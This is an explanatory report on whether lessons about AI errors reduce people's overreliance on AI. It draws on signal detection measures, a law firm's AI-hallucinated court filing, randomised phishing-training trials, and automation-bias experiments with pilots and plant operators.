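# Does teaching users about AI failure modes reduce overreliance?

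## What is overreliance on AI, and how can anyone tell whether a lesson has reduced it?

Overreliance on AI means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. Examples include a student copying a false date from a chatbot and a doctor accepting an AI's mistaken reading of a scan. The most common remedy is for employers and schools to teach people how AI systems fail and tell them to check the output, but this might not work.

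In April 2026 the New York law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) wrote to a federal bankruptcy judge to admit that a motion it had filed nine days earlier contained AI "hallucinations", the usual term for things a language model makes up. The firm listed about three dozen errors, including invented passages from real cases, and opposing lawyers had spotted some of them first, according to The Star's *AI ‘hallucinations’ created errors in court filing, top law firm says* (2026). The firm had warned its lawyers about this problem. It requires everyone to finish two training modules before they can use generative AI tools, and it tracks who has finished them. The modules instruct lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything", according to the firm's account in Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case*.

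One embarrassing motion can't show that the training failed. The firm's lawyers may catch invented citations every week because of it, and untrained lawyers might have done far worse. To find out whether the training worked, someone has to compare people who got it with people who didn't.

Researchers have done that many times for phishing, which makes phishing training the natural comparison. A phishing email imitates a bank or a colleague to get the reader to click a link or hand over a password. It arrives among many genuine messages that look much like it, and the reader, busy with other work, has to decide whether to trust it. A lawyer whose otherwise sound AI draft contains a fabricated citation is in much the same position. In both cases, an organisation hopes a lesson will make ordinary people better at catching something rare and plausible. Other relevant evidence comes from decades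 of work on pilots and plant operators who supervise automated systems, and from recent experiments in which people get a lesson or a warning before they work with an AI.

### The terms

Overreliance is a behavior, regardless of how the person feels about the AI. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress this in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*: a programmer who accepts AI-written code with a security hole has overrelied, even if the programmer thinks poorly of the tool. The rate of overreliance is the share of wrong outputs that a person accepts.

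Underreliance is the opposite mistake, rejecting correct output, and is measured as the share of correct outputs that a person rejects. Appropriate reliance requires both telling correct output from incorrect output and acting on the difference. A lawyer who senses that a citation looks odd but files it anyway, because the deadline is in an hour, has done only the first.

Some older terms come from research on automation. Automation bias is using an automated cue instead of searching for information oneself, and making errors as a result. These can be commission errors or omission errors. A commission error is following a wrong recommendation, such as citing a case that the AI invented. An omission error is missing a problem because the automation did not flag it, as when a lawyer asks an AI to check a draft, it reports no problems, and the lawyer stops looking. Complacency is checking an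 automated system less than its reliability warrants. A complacent person can go a long time without making an error if the system keeps being right.

Most experiments on AI advice give people an answer and record whether they accept it. This design detects commission errors but provides little evidence about omission errors, where there may be no wrong answer on the screen to accept.

### Why a fall in overreliance proves little by itself

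Anyone can cut their overreliance to zero by rejecting everything the AI produces, but they would also reject everything it gets right. So if a study reports only how many wrong answers people accepted before and after a lesson, readers can't tell whether people learned to spot errors or just became more likely to reject any answer, right or wrong.

Many studies don't measure underreliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that used objective measures of appropriate reliance. Thirteen had a metric for overreliance and only eight had one for underreliance, though some of the others used different measures that capture similar things.

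Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates the two kinds of change. Suppose each AI answer looks more or less sound to the user. Right answers look sounder on average, but some wrong answers look excellent and some right ones look dubious. The user accepts any answer that looks sounder than a certain cut-off. Discrimination is how far apart right and wrong answers look to the user, and the response threshold is where the user sets the cut-off.

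The usual measure of discrimination is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

d′ = z(share of right output accepted) − z(share of wrong output accepted)

The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(90%) is about 1.28. A d′ of zero means the user accepts right and wrong output equally often, which is no better than guessing. A common measure of the threshold is c, the sum of the same two z-values multiplied by −1/2. It is negative for users who lean towards accepting output and positive for those who lean towards rejecting it.

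Suppose a user accepts 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, which gives a d′ of 1.28 − 0.25, or about 1.03. After a lesson on AI errors, the user accepts 80% of right answers and 43% of wrong ones. Overreliance has fallen by 17 percentage points, but d′ is 0.84 + 0.18, or about 1.02, which differs from the earlier value only because of rounding. The user's threshold for accepting an answer has risen, with c going from about −0.77 to about −0.33, but the user is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

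The practical effect depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose 950 of every 1,000 answers are right. The table compares the cautious user with one whose lesson improved their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and who therefore accepts just as few wrong answers but still accepts 90% of the right ones.

| | Before any lesson | After a lesson that only adds caution | After a lesson that improves discrimination |
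|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 60% | 43% | 43% |
| d′ | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.46 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 50 | 30 | about 21 | about 21 |
| Right answers rejected, out of 950 | 95 | 190 | 95 |

The cautious user accepts about 9 fewer wrong answers but also rejects 95 more right ones. The user with better discrimination achieves the same reduction without rejecting any more right ones. Both lessons would get the same score in a study that recorded only overreliance.

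The cautious lesson might still be worthwhile. Rejecting a right answer may waste a few minutes on needless checking, while a fake citation in a court filing can do much more harm. On these numbers, the lesson does more good than harm if accepting a wrong answer is more than about eleven times as damaging as rejecting a right one. That seems easy to believe for a law firm, but not for someone asking a chatbot how long to boil an egg.

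A lesson's measured effect depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong, and experiments tend to set that rate high. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting deepfakes. The AI was right 77% of the time. At that accuracy, the same lesson would make the cautious user lose about two right answers for each wrong one avoided, compared with eleven at 95% accuracy. So a lesson that only makes people warier will look better in a typical experiment than it would with an AI that seldom errs.

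Berger and colleagues also used signal detection to study what goes wrong when people take advice from an AI. They took the idea from *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024), which proposed it for people whose job is to catch an AI's inaccurate or unfair outputs. (Somebody has to choose a standard of fairness before an unfair output can count as a miss.) When people in Berger and colleagues' study initially disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% of the cases where it was wrong. Those two averages give a d′ of roughly 0.43, which means people were poor at telling right advice from wrong.

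They also show people leaning towards rejecting the AI's advice. In about 14% of all cases someone stuck to a wrong answer against correct advice, and in under 3% someone gave up a right answer for a wrong one. If people generally behave this way, teaching them scepticism would push them in the wrong direction. I wouldn't assume the finding applies to chatbots, because most of these AI systems were classifiers that offered a label or a probability, and a page of confident prose may well be harder to resist.

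### Different studies count different things

The d′ of 0.43 isn't comparable with the 1.03 in the worked example, because the example includes all outputs and Berger and colleagues count only disagreements. Researchers have not settled on one method. Raees and Papangelis found that ten of the 22 studies they reviewed used what they call the traditional view, in which accepting any wrong output is overreliance and rejecting any right output is underreliance. This report uses that definition. Another ten used the "appropriateness" view, which counts only cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's. The remaining two measured whether the AI's influence on the person was helpful or harmful overall.

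*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts overreliance only when a person starts out right, receives wrong advice and switches. There is good reason to leave out cases where the person and the AI already agree, since nobody can infer reliance from them. Someone who believed a false date before the chatbot repeated it wasn't misled by the chatbot. But that person still has the wrong date, and a lesson about AI errors is supposed to make people check in such cases.

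The choice changes the numbers a lot. In Berger and colleagues' data, people accepted 20% of wrong advice when they had disagreed with it. But the AI was wrong in about 23 of every 100 cases, and in roughly 10 of those 23 the person had already made the same mistake. If those people kept their answers, as Berger and colleagues assume, then people accepted about 55% of all the wrong advice. By the same arithmetic, they accepted about 82% of the right advice, which puts them fairly close to the imaginary user above.

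*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams that could consult two AI systems while answering quiz questions, usefully reports both errors. The teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to be helped, and the AI misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out correct. This overreliance rate rose above 10% when both AI systems gave the same wrong answer. Comparing the 1.7% with the earlier 55% wouldn't show which people were more gullible, because the 1.7% is a share of cases where a team started out correct, while the 55% is a share of all wrong outputs.

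To find out where people disagree with an AI, a researcher has to get their own answers first. In 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review, participants answered, saw the AI's advice, and could then revise their answers. Outside a laboratory, people mostly ask the AI before working out their own answer, so this procedure may make participants more independent than they would otherwise be.

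Chatbots make overreliance harder to measure. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that the standard measures assume a single decision and an answer that is either right or wrong. A conversation may run for twenty turns, with the AI's early suggestions shaping the user's later questions, and the final text may be sound except for two false statements. In the bankruptcy motion, for example, it is unclear whether the lawyers accepted one wrong output or a few dozen wrong citations along with many right ones. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest finer measures, such as how much of the AI's wording survives into the final draft, and controlled studies with planted errors, so that the researcher knows which sentences are false.

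They also suggest judging reliance by its outcome, so that a person who relied on the AI and failed to get what they wanted has overrelied. This helps with questions that have no right answer, like whether to change careers. But by this definition, someone who follows good advice and is unlucky has also overrelied.

### Four kinds of success

When somebody reports that a lesson on AI errors worked, they may mean any of four things: learners knew more afterwards, they said they trusted AI less or intended to check it more, they accepted fewer wrong answers in a task, or less harm followed when they used AI in real life. Success on one of these doesn't guarantee success on the next.

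Knowledge of AI failure modes is the easiest outcome to measure, because a quiz is enough. But a lawyer can correctly answer a question about hallucinated citations and still fail to look one up. Besides knowing that AI systems invent cases, the lawyer has to suspect the particular case at hand and have time to check it in a legal database.

Stated trust is also easy to measure, and researchers often ask about it. But Ibrahim and colleagues note that trust and reliance are not related in a simple, linear way, because people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. A tired person may use a tool they distrust. In their work on measurement, Raees and Papangelis also conclude that ratings of trust and confidence don't show whether people rely on AI appropriately. Even when trust really drops, users may have become better at telling good AI output from bad, or they may only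 have become less willing to accept any of it. Stated intentions are weak evidence too, because people can write "I will always verify" on a questionnaire and not do it.

Behaviour in a task is much better evidence, particularly when the study reports both overreliance and underreliance, but the task usually differs from real work. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI. Many used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise, and few followed people over time. When a session opens with a lesson on AI errors, participants can also guess what the researcher is looking for, a hint that an employee with forty documents to get through three months later doesn't have.

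Harm in real use matters most, but it is the hardest outcome to study. A wrong answer that a user accepts may do no damage, because a colleague catches it or because the error doesn't matter. Serious damage is rare enough that a trial would need a great many people to detect a change. Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models label 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases where AI caused trouble, and counted a case as overreliance only if all three agreed. The yearly number of such incidents has risen as AI has spread, and they have made up a sustained share of all reported incidents over the decade to 2025. This is good evidence that overreliance exists outside the laboratory. It can't show whether teaching reduces overreliance, because the database doesn't record who had been taught, and nobody counts the times a person checked an AI's answer and fixed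 a mistake.

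## Does phishing training stop employees from clicking?

Phishing training has made little difference when employers have compared trained staff with a randomly chosen group who got no lesson. In the most careful of these trials, training lowered the share of people who clicked by 1.7 percentage points. In another, trained staff did slightly worse than untrained staff. Employers can measure this because they know who has had a lesson, and they can send all their staff a harmless fake attack and count who clicks. A database of AI incidents doesn't allow this kind of test.

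### How employers teach people about phishing

Many employers combine an annual awareness course with embedded phishing training. At UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre in California, the personnel software assigns the annual course to new employees, who have a few weeks to finish it. They watch videos about security threats, especially phishing, and answer quiz questions. The software assigns the course again a year after they finish.

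Embedded phishing training takes place during the normal working day. Roughly once a month, the employer sends staff a fake phishing email, usually with the help of a company that sells this service. The cover story, which security researchers call the lure, might be that a colleague has shared a document or that the vacation policy has changed. People who ignore the email hear nothing more. People who click the link land on a web page that tells them they fell for a test and explains how to spot such emails. They can click a button at the bottom to confirm that they have finished the lesson, but at UC San Diego Health they could close the page instead.

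The theory is that people learn best right after making a mistake. Anyone who doesn't click therefore gets no lesson that month, even if they missed the email only because they were on holiday.

### The early studies

Ponnurangam Kumaraguru and colleagues proposed embedded training in the 2000s. Drawing on research about learning, they argued that people should practise on a realistic email and get feedback at once. Laboratory studies, in which volunteers played a role, handled a set of emails and received lessons when they made mistakes, mostly supported them. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reviews this earlier work and reports that the volunteers got better at identifying phishing and remembered what they had learned for at least several days.

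But volunteers in a laboratory have no other work to do during the training. In one study they spent 15 minutes on it, far longer than most employees spend on a lesson that interrupts their work.

Kumaraguru's team and, much later, Doron Hillman and colleagues followed employees at work and found that fewer fell for fake emails as the training went on. Ho and colleagues point out that these studies had no true control group, so nobody can tell whether the staff improved or the later emails were easier to spot. This is a serious problem because some lures fool fifteen times as many people as others.

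### The UC San Diego Health trial

Ho and colleagues analysed a trial that avoids the problem. UC San Diego Health randomly assigned 19,789 employees to five groups and sent each person one fake phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. It used ten lures and varied their order so that each lure went to people in all five groups.

Four groups got a lesson whenever they clicked a phishing link. One group saw a standard page of tips and another worked through a standard question-and-answer exercise. The other two got versions of these lessons that pointed out the warning signs in the email that had just fooled them. The control group saw only an error page, as if the link were broken.

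Averaged over the ten lures, about 13.8% of the control group clicked, compared with about 12.0% of the people in the lesson groups. The gap before rounding is 1.7 points. It is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small next to the differences between lures, as a selection of them makes clear:

| Lure | Clicked, control group | Clicked, the four lesson groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password reset | 1.6% | 1.5% to 2.4% |
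| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.0% to 1.3% |
| Open enrolment for benefits | 9.0% | 6.7% to 7.0% |
| Building evacuation plan | 11.7% | 8.3% to 9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4% to 20.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9% to 32.0% |

A click rate measured after training is weak evidence about the training, because it also depends on how tempting the phishing email is. An employer could make its training look effective by sending a tempting email about vacation in January, before the training, and a less tempting one about passwords in December, after it. *A Systematic Review of Residual Risk in Cybersecurity Awareness Training*, which covers 26 studies from 2008 to 2025, reports that more than 10% of people often still fell for phishing after training. That could be a good or very bad result, depending on the emails used.

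Ho and colleagues conclude that training in its usual form is unlikely to have much practical value, which seems right for an employer deciding whether to buy it. However, the 1.7-point gap understates a lesson's effect on the people who saw one. Fewer than 10% of staff clicked in the first month and 44% never clicked, so for most of the trial, most people in the lesson groups hadn't yet seen a lesson. If the whole gap came from the people who had seen one, they must have clicked at least three points less often than they otherwise would have.

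Even those people mostly didn't read the lesson. Over half of lesson sessions ended within 10 seconds. In 37% to 51% of sessions, depending on the type of lesson, people closed the page immediately, although some of these sessions may only appear that short because software blocked the page's scripts. People completed only 24% of sessions. They were about as likely to complete a repeat lesson as their first one, so they weren't just tired of seeing it again.

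People who finished an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking on later emails than people who were offered one and hadn't finished it. The lessons may have worked, or people who finish security lessons may also read email more carefully. Ho and colleagues doubt that the second explanation is enough, because people who finished the static pages did no better than those who didn't. But the interactive lessons took more effort to finish, because people had to answer every question. Only 16% of sessions with the standard interactive lesson were finished, compared with 33% for the standard static page, so the people who finished may have been an unusually careful group.

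The trial provides weaker evidence about the annual course because everyone had to take it, so there was no untrained group. Ho and colleagues instead compared people by how recently they had taken it. People who had completed it within the past month clicked about as often as people who were overdue to take it again. This is only a correlation, and it would miss any benefit that stays constant for a year or more. Such a benefit seems unlikely, though, because earlier studies found that people's scores on security quizzes dropped back within months.

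### Trials at other employers

An earlier randomised trial by Deanna Caputo and colleagues, with 1,359 employees, also tested a static lesson page. After three rounds of fake emails, they found no significant difference between employees who got the lesson and those who didn't.

In one much larger trial, the lessons seem to have backfired. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) describes the trial, which ran for 15 months at a company with more than 56,000 employees in areas such as logistics and finance. The company sent eight fake phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees. A randomly chosen half saw a lesson page if they did something dangerous, such as entering a password on the fake website, and the other half saw no lesson.

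Employees in the half with lessons took 2,730 dangerous actions, compared with 2,155 in the half without. That is about 4.6% of the emails sent, compared with 3.7%. The difference is small for any single employee, but it means over a quarter more dangerous actions overall, and it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Lain and colleagues suggest that the lesson made people do worse by giving them a false sense of security. In a questionnaire after the trial, 43% of those who remembered the lesson page agreed that seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40% agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Only 151 people completed the questionnaire, so this explanation is no more than a plausible guess. In a later study, some employees similarly mistook the test for a real attack and thought the lesson page meant that the IT department had stopped it.

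The later study, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024), mainly examined which part of embedded training makes it effective. A Swiss company sent three fake phishing emails over six weeks to 4,554 employees. Some of those who failed a test saw the usual lesson page. Others saw no lesson but got an email the next morning, with their manager copied in, warning that another failure would mean compulsory training. People in the control group never found out they had failed.

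Among people who fell for at least one email, 7.9% of the control group fell for all three, compared with 0.7% of those who got the lesson and 1.5% of those who got the warning. These percentages represent about ten, one and two people, respectively, so they are unreliable. Clicks provide more data, and the warning did better than the lesson on that measure. In the warning group, 6.6% clicked on all three emails, compared with 12.6% in the lesson group.

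Lain and colleagues conclude that embedded training helps by reminding people that phishing exists, and that the lesson's content adds nothing. The results suggest that the teaching is unnecessary, since a message without any worked at least as well. They don't quite prove that a reminder is enough, because that message was an email copied to the employee's boss, which is also a threat.

All these lessons were optional, and most people probably skip optional lessons. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) studied mandatory training at a US financial technology firm. One group of employees watched video lectures and took a quiz. A second group got the same lectures, followed by interactive exercises in picking out the suspicious parts of sample emails. Both groups had to finish before the test began, while a small control group was trained after the study.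 Within three months, each of the 12,511 participants received one fake phishing email.

In the control group 9.8% clicked, compared with 10.5% of trained staff. The exercises made no significant difference either. Click rates did rise with the difficulty of the email, from 7.0% for easy emails to 15.0% for hard ones. The firm's security staff had graded difficulty using a scale from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which considers how many giveaways an email contains and how well it fits the recipient's work.

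The paper's title is stronger than its data. The firm had to train nearly everyone to comply with regulations, which left only 462 people in the control group. With a group that small, the training's true effect could be anything from a click rate about 2 points lower to one about 3.5 points higher, a range that includes the 1.7-point benefit at UC San Diego Health. Training may also have helped with hard lures, since the trained staff's click rate, relative to the control group's, was about nine points better on hard lures than on easy ones. But at most about 170 people in the control group received a hard lure, so this result needs replication before anyone relies on it.

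None of these trials counted the genuine emails that trained staff wrongly ignored, so even the small benefits might only reflect general caution.

### Are some people just prone to clicking?

Employers often keep lists of staff who repeatedly click on phishing links, and send them more lessons. Whether this makes sense depends on why those employees keep clicking.

*Research Note—Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) examines the records of 19,341 staff at a US university, who received 17 rounds of fake phishing emails between 2016 and 2020. People who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for people who hadn't. Either clicking and seeing the lesson made people more likely to click again, or some people were already more prone to clicking because of their jobs or habits.

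In one of Hydari and colleagues' statistical models, stable differences between people account for roughly 85% to 90% of the tendency for those who clicked last time to click again. Having clicked last time raises the chance of clicking next time by only 1.4 percentage points in that model. In their preferred model, which also adjusts for how earlier clicks determine who gets a lesson, the increase is 7.1 points. They treat the two figures as lower and upper bounds. If the true increase is near the upper bound, stable differences explain well under half of the tendency.

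People who clicked on one phishing email were more likely to click on the next, by about 4 points if the two emails had no tricks in common and about 11 points if they used all the same ones. The difference suggests that people are vulnerable to particular tricks. Neither increase is encouraging for the lessons, but they don't prove that the lessons did harm. Everyone who clicked saw a lesson page, so the records can't separate the effect of the lesson from the effect of having clicked.

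The design of the lesson page seemed to matter a great deal. People who clicked and then saw a page with none of the features that Hydari and colleagues studied were about 6.2 points more likely to click next time. The increase was only 1.3 points after pages that addressed the emotions or mental shortcuts that phishing exploits, and 0.1 points if those pages also urged people to report suspicious emails. Pages that displayed the phishing email with its warning signs marked did slightly worse than pages that didn't.

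This is the most hopeful recent finding about lesson design, but it doesn't come from a randomized experiment. Each of the 17 emails had its own lesson page, and with so few pairings, it is hard to tell whether the page, the email, or something else happening at the university at the time made the difference. Since everyone who clicked saw some page, even the best pages may only have brought people back to where they would have been had they never clicked.

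### The best case for training

Several studies report large improvements. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) followed more than 1,300 employees of 20 companies in one European group for a year. Anyone who fell for a fake email had to complete a short lesson before going back to work. The failure rate fell from 8.5% in January, before these lessons began, to an average of 4.2% in the last three months of the year.

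This halving may be real, but the study had no untrained group, and its lures varied even more in how many people fell for them than those in San Diego. 36% of recipients fell for one lure, and nobody fell for two others. Tóth and colleagues also stress that about 70% of the people who failed once didn't fail again, but that isn't evidence of learning. Staff failed 5.1% of the tests overall and received about ten emails each. If everyone had a 5.1% chance of failing each test and nobody learned anything, about 78% of the people who failed at all would have failed only once.

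*A Study of Different Awareness Campaigns in a Company* (Gamisch and Pöhn, 2023) reports an even bigger drop at an IT firm with around 100 employees. Before training, 17% of staff entered data on a fake login page, and afterwards 5% did. Again there was no untrained group, and the second test used a different email. But the firm randomly assigned people to three kinds of training, so comparing those is more informative. After a live online session, ten of about 28 people reported the second fake email to the support team, compared with six after a quiz and three after an email with written advice.

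Reporting may be a better goal for training than not clicking, since one quick report can help protect a whole company. Training that increased reporting could be worthwhile even if it had no effect on clicks. So far, the larger studies offer little evidence that training increases reporting. In Rozema and Davis's trial, 9.7% of trained staff reported the fake email, compared with 8.9% of the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Hydari and colleagues found that people who had clicked and seen a lesson were 0.8 percentage points more likely to report the next email. The San Diego trial didn't measure reporting.

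A meta-analysis by Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg (2024) combined the results of 69 studies of cybersecurity training and found an overall effect of 0.75 standard deviations, which most psychologists would call fairly large. The effect was 1.02 for knowledge and attitudes but 0.36 for behaviour. The margin of error for behaviour ran from −0.09 to 0.80, so the true effect could be large or nothing at all. Prümmer told Cybersecurity Dive that the field has become "extremely good at changing these precursors to behaviour, but not the actual behaviour".

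The literature search for this meta-analysis ended in August 2023, according to Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *the way forward for cybersecurity training programs*. The meta-analysis therefore does not include the San Diego trial, the study of warning emails or the trial at the financial firm, all of which would probably have lowered the figure for behaviour.

Hardly any of this research covers real attacks. An exception is a study of 7,089 organisations in Korea by Eunkyung Kweon and colleagues. Organisations that spent more time on security training had fewer incidents, which is the outcome employers care about most. But an organisation that takes training seriously probably takes the rest of its security seriously too, so we can't tell from the correlation whether the training or the other security measures prevented the incidents.

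### How quickly the effect wears off

People seem to quickly lose what they gain from a lesson. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which quiz scores rose after a security course but had returned to their old level four or five months later. In another study, the improvement from a single session had disappeared after one month. In their 2024 study, Lain and colleagues assumed, based on earlier work, that the effect of a phishing exercise lasts about 10 to 30 days.

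This may partly explain why the 2024 study found a benefit and the 15-month trial at the larger company didn't. The 2024 study sent three emails in six weeks, so many people got the next test while they still remembered the last one. The longer trial emailed each person about every two months, by which time most of the effect would have gone. But timing doesn't explain why the lessons in the longer trial apparently did harm.

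If the effect fades within weeks, an annual course leaves people without it for most of the year. Even recent training may not protect them. At the companies that Tóth and colleagues studied, new employees had to take an online course and answer at least eight of ten questions correctly before they could use internal systems. Yet during hiring periods, newcomers made up less than 10% of the workforce but about a quarter of the people who fell for fake emails. Newcomers don't yet know what a normal message from the personnel department looks like, and a general phishing course can't teach them that.

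### Would better lessons work?

Supporters of training can point out that most employees in these trials closed the page within seconds, so they received little real training. Perhaps the remedy is to require employees to finish the lessons, or to write lessons worth finishing.

Making people finish the training hasn't helped much so far. All the staff at the financial firm completed theirs, and no benefit was found. Lain and colleagues made the lesson compulsory for people who had failed twice and saw no significant improvement, but the study used only three emails, so these people had at most one more chance to improve. Sending the lesson the next morning, when people might be less rushed, worked about as well as showing it immediately. Offering a box of chocolates for reporting a fake email had no observable benefit.

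William Gordon and colleagues tested a more intensive course at another US healthcare system, for employees who had failed at least five tests. Over the next five tests, these employees still failed more often than other employees. But they would probably have done so without the course too, so it might have helped them somewhat.

Better lessons should help if people click because they don't know what phishing looks like, but employees interviewed by Lain and colleagues blamed a lack of time and attention. Even those who had failed at least two of the three tests said the lessons contained little that was new or useful to them. The meta-analysis fits this account, since training greatly increased knowledge but changed behaviour much less.

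Better lesson design might still help. Nobody has run a large randomised trial of the emotion-focused pages that looked promising at the university, or of live teaching like the sessions at the small IT firm. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that very different methods, such as an instructor who explains each person's own mistakes, might do much better than a web page. But these methods would cost much more, and employers would have to repeat them every few months if the effect fades as fast as it seems to.

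The best result from San Diego was a 19% reduction in the odds of clicking. If the interactive lessons caused all of that reduction and every employee finished one, about 26% of employees would still click on the vacation email, instead of 31%. Since an attacker may need only one password, Ho and colleagues think the money would probably be better spent on technical defences, such as login methods that don't depend on the employee noticing anything.

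## What happened when pilots and plant operators were trained against automation bias?

Training reduced automation bias in several experiments but did not eliminate it. Telling people that an automated aid could fail wasn't enough by itself. People who had seen the aid fail did much better, but mainly at catching the kind of failure they had seen.

Participants in laboratory experiments on automation sat through all of their training, unlike many employees in the phishing trials, and were usually tested the same day. Teaching people about a system's errors should therefore be most likely to work in these experiments.

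### Students who knew that the aid could fail

In *Automation*, a final report to NASA, Skitka compared 80 students on a simple flight simulator, half with an automated aid and half without. Everyone steered with a joystick, pressed a button when the aircraft passed a marker on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges moved into a red zone. The aid announced these events and recommended a response. Skitka warned the students with the aid that it could miss events and give wrong directions, and told them the map and gauges were always accurate.

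Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong direction for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. They could have caught every wrong direction by looking at another part of the same screen.

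Only three of the 40 students described the aid as fully reliable afterwards, and even those three estimated that it had sometimes failed. On average, the students guessed that it had announced about 81% of events, when it had announced 94%. They relied on the aid too much even though they underestimated its reliability. A lesson that only lowered their opinion of it would have made their estimates even less accurate.

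The participants behaved much like the imaginary AI user in the worked example on signal detection. They responded correctly to about 94% of events when the aid was right and followed it about 65% of the time when it was wrong, which gives a d′ of roughly 1.2. They had the knowledge and the accurate gauges to tell right directions from wrong ones almost perfectly, but they often didn't check the gauges.

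Relying on the aid was still reasonable. Students with it handled about 89 of the 100 events correctly, compared with 84 for students without it. Someone who followed every direction from the aid and ignored everything else would have scored 88.

Every student with the aid got the warning, so the experiment doesn't prove that the warning was useless. Unwarned students might have done even worse. Beliefs about the aid may also have mattered. In Skitka's table of correlations, students who gave higher estimates of how often the aid was wrong followed fewer of its wrong directions. (The text draws the opposite conclusion, apparently because it treats a high estimate of the aid's failures as a high estimate of its reliability.) But a student who catches a wrong direction will remember more failures than one who follows it without noticing, so the errors may explain the beliefs instead.

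### Instructions, prompts and a second person

In another experiment, Skitka compared three kinds of training. The 144 students flew alone or in pairs, always with the aid. Some learned that they could check its directions against the map and gauges. Others learned that they must check every direction. The rest were also told that they must check, and they learned about automation bias, the two kinds of error it leads to and how watching the instruments can prevent them. Half of the participants also saw the word "Verify" beside each direction.

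The explanation reduced commission errors. Participants who got it followed 2.59 of six wrong directions, compared with 3.31 for those who were only ordered to check and 3.84 for those whose basic training taught them that they could check. That is about a third fewer than with the basic training, but they still followed 43% of the wrong directions.

The training made no significant difference to omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Published abstracts differ on which kind of error the training reduced, but the averages in the NASA report show that it was commission errors, as does the abstract of the journal version by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick.

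The difference between the two errors makes sense because a wrong direction appears on the screen, where a student who remembers the lesson can check it. Nothing prompts the student to look for an unannounced event, so catching one requires watching the gauges constantly while steering. If the same applies to AI, a lesson may help a lawyer question a citation that an AI supplied but not find a problem that it overlooked.

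Neither the "Verify" prompt nor the second person significantly affected either kind of error. The prompt appeared beside every direction, and nearly all directions were right, so participants may have soon stopped noticing it. The order to check also had no significant effect, though those who received it made somewhat fewer commission errors than those with the basic training. Each kind of training had only about 32 crews or solo flyers, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

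Skitka doesn't report how each group responded when the aid was right, so the explanation might have made some participants reject good directions as well as bad ones. This is less of a worry than with AI advice in general, because anyone who looked at the gauges would have seen that the good directions were good.

Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested a possible addition to training, which was to hold professional pilots accountable for their performance in simulated flights. This had no significant effect on the pilots' errors. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have made them more careful, or careful pilots may just be more likely to describe themselves as accountable.

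### Hearing about failures and experiencing them

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested whether people learn more from experiencing a failure than from being warned about one. They asked 24 engineering students in Berlin to supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system, and excluded one student who didn't follow the procedure.

The students spent a four-hour session learning to identify and fix faults by hand. In a second session, they learned to use an automated aid that raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a series of repairs. The researchers told all of them that the aid could fail and warned them to check it.

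Everyone then practised on ten faults. For one group, the aid detected and diagnosed all ten correctly. For the other group, it raised no alarm for two, and the experimenter gave feedback to make sure the students knew about these misses. The first group had therefore only heard about failures, while the second had also experienced them.

In the test, both groups worked with the aid for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth, handled two more correctly and missed the thirteenth. For the last fault, it raised the alarm but gave a wrong diagnosis.

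| | Told that the aid could fail | Told, and experienced missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Readings requested per minute when no alarm was on | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Failed to notice the first missed fault in time | 80% | 18% |
| Failed to notice the second missed fault in time | 22% | 18% |
| Relevant readings checked before accepting a diagnosis | about 60% | about 60% |
| Accepted the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

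The effect on the first missed fault is very large, though the percentages represent only about eight of ten people and two of eleven. Most students who received only the warning were unprepared. By the second missed fault, the two groups were nearly level, apparently because the first group had learned about as much from a single miss during the test as the second group had learned in practice.

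So the practice helped by letting people experience their first failure when it could do no harm. That may be very valuable in a chemical plant or a cockpit, where a first failure could be fatal. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) also focus on the first failure after a run of correct advice, because that is when an operator has had the most time to get used to a system that works.

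The practice didn't help students catch the wrong diagnosis. Of the 23 students, 17 accepted it, and the two groups did about equally badly. Students who had experienced missed alarms had learned to watch for faults that the aid didn't report, but they didn't check its diagnoses any more thoroughly than the other students did.

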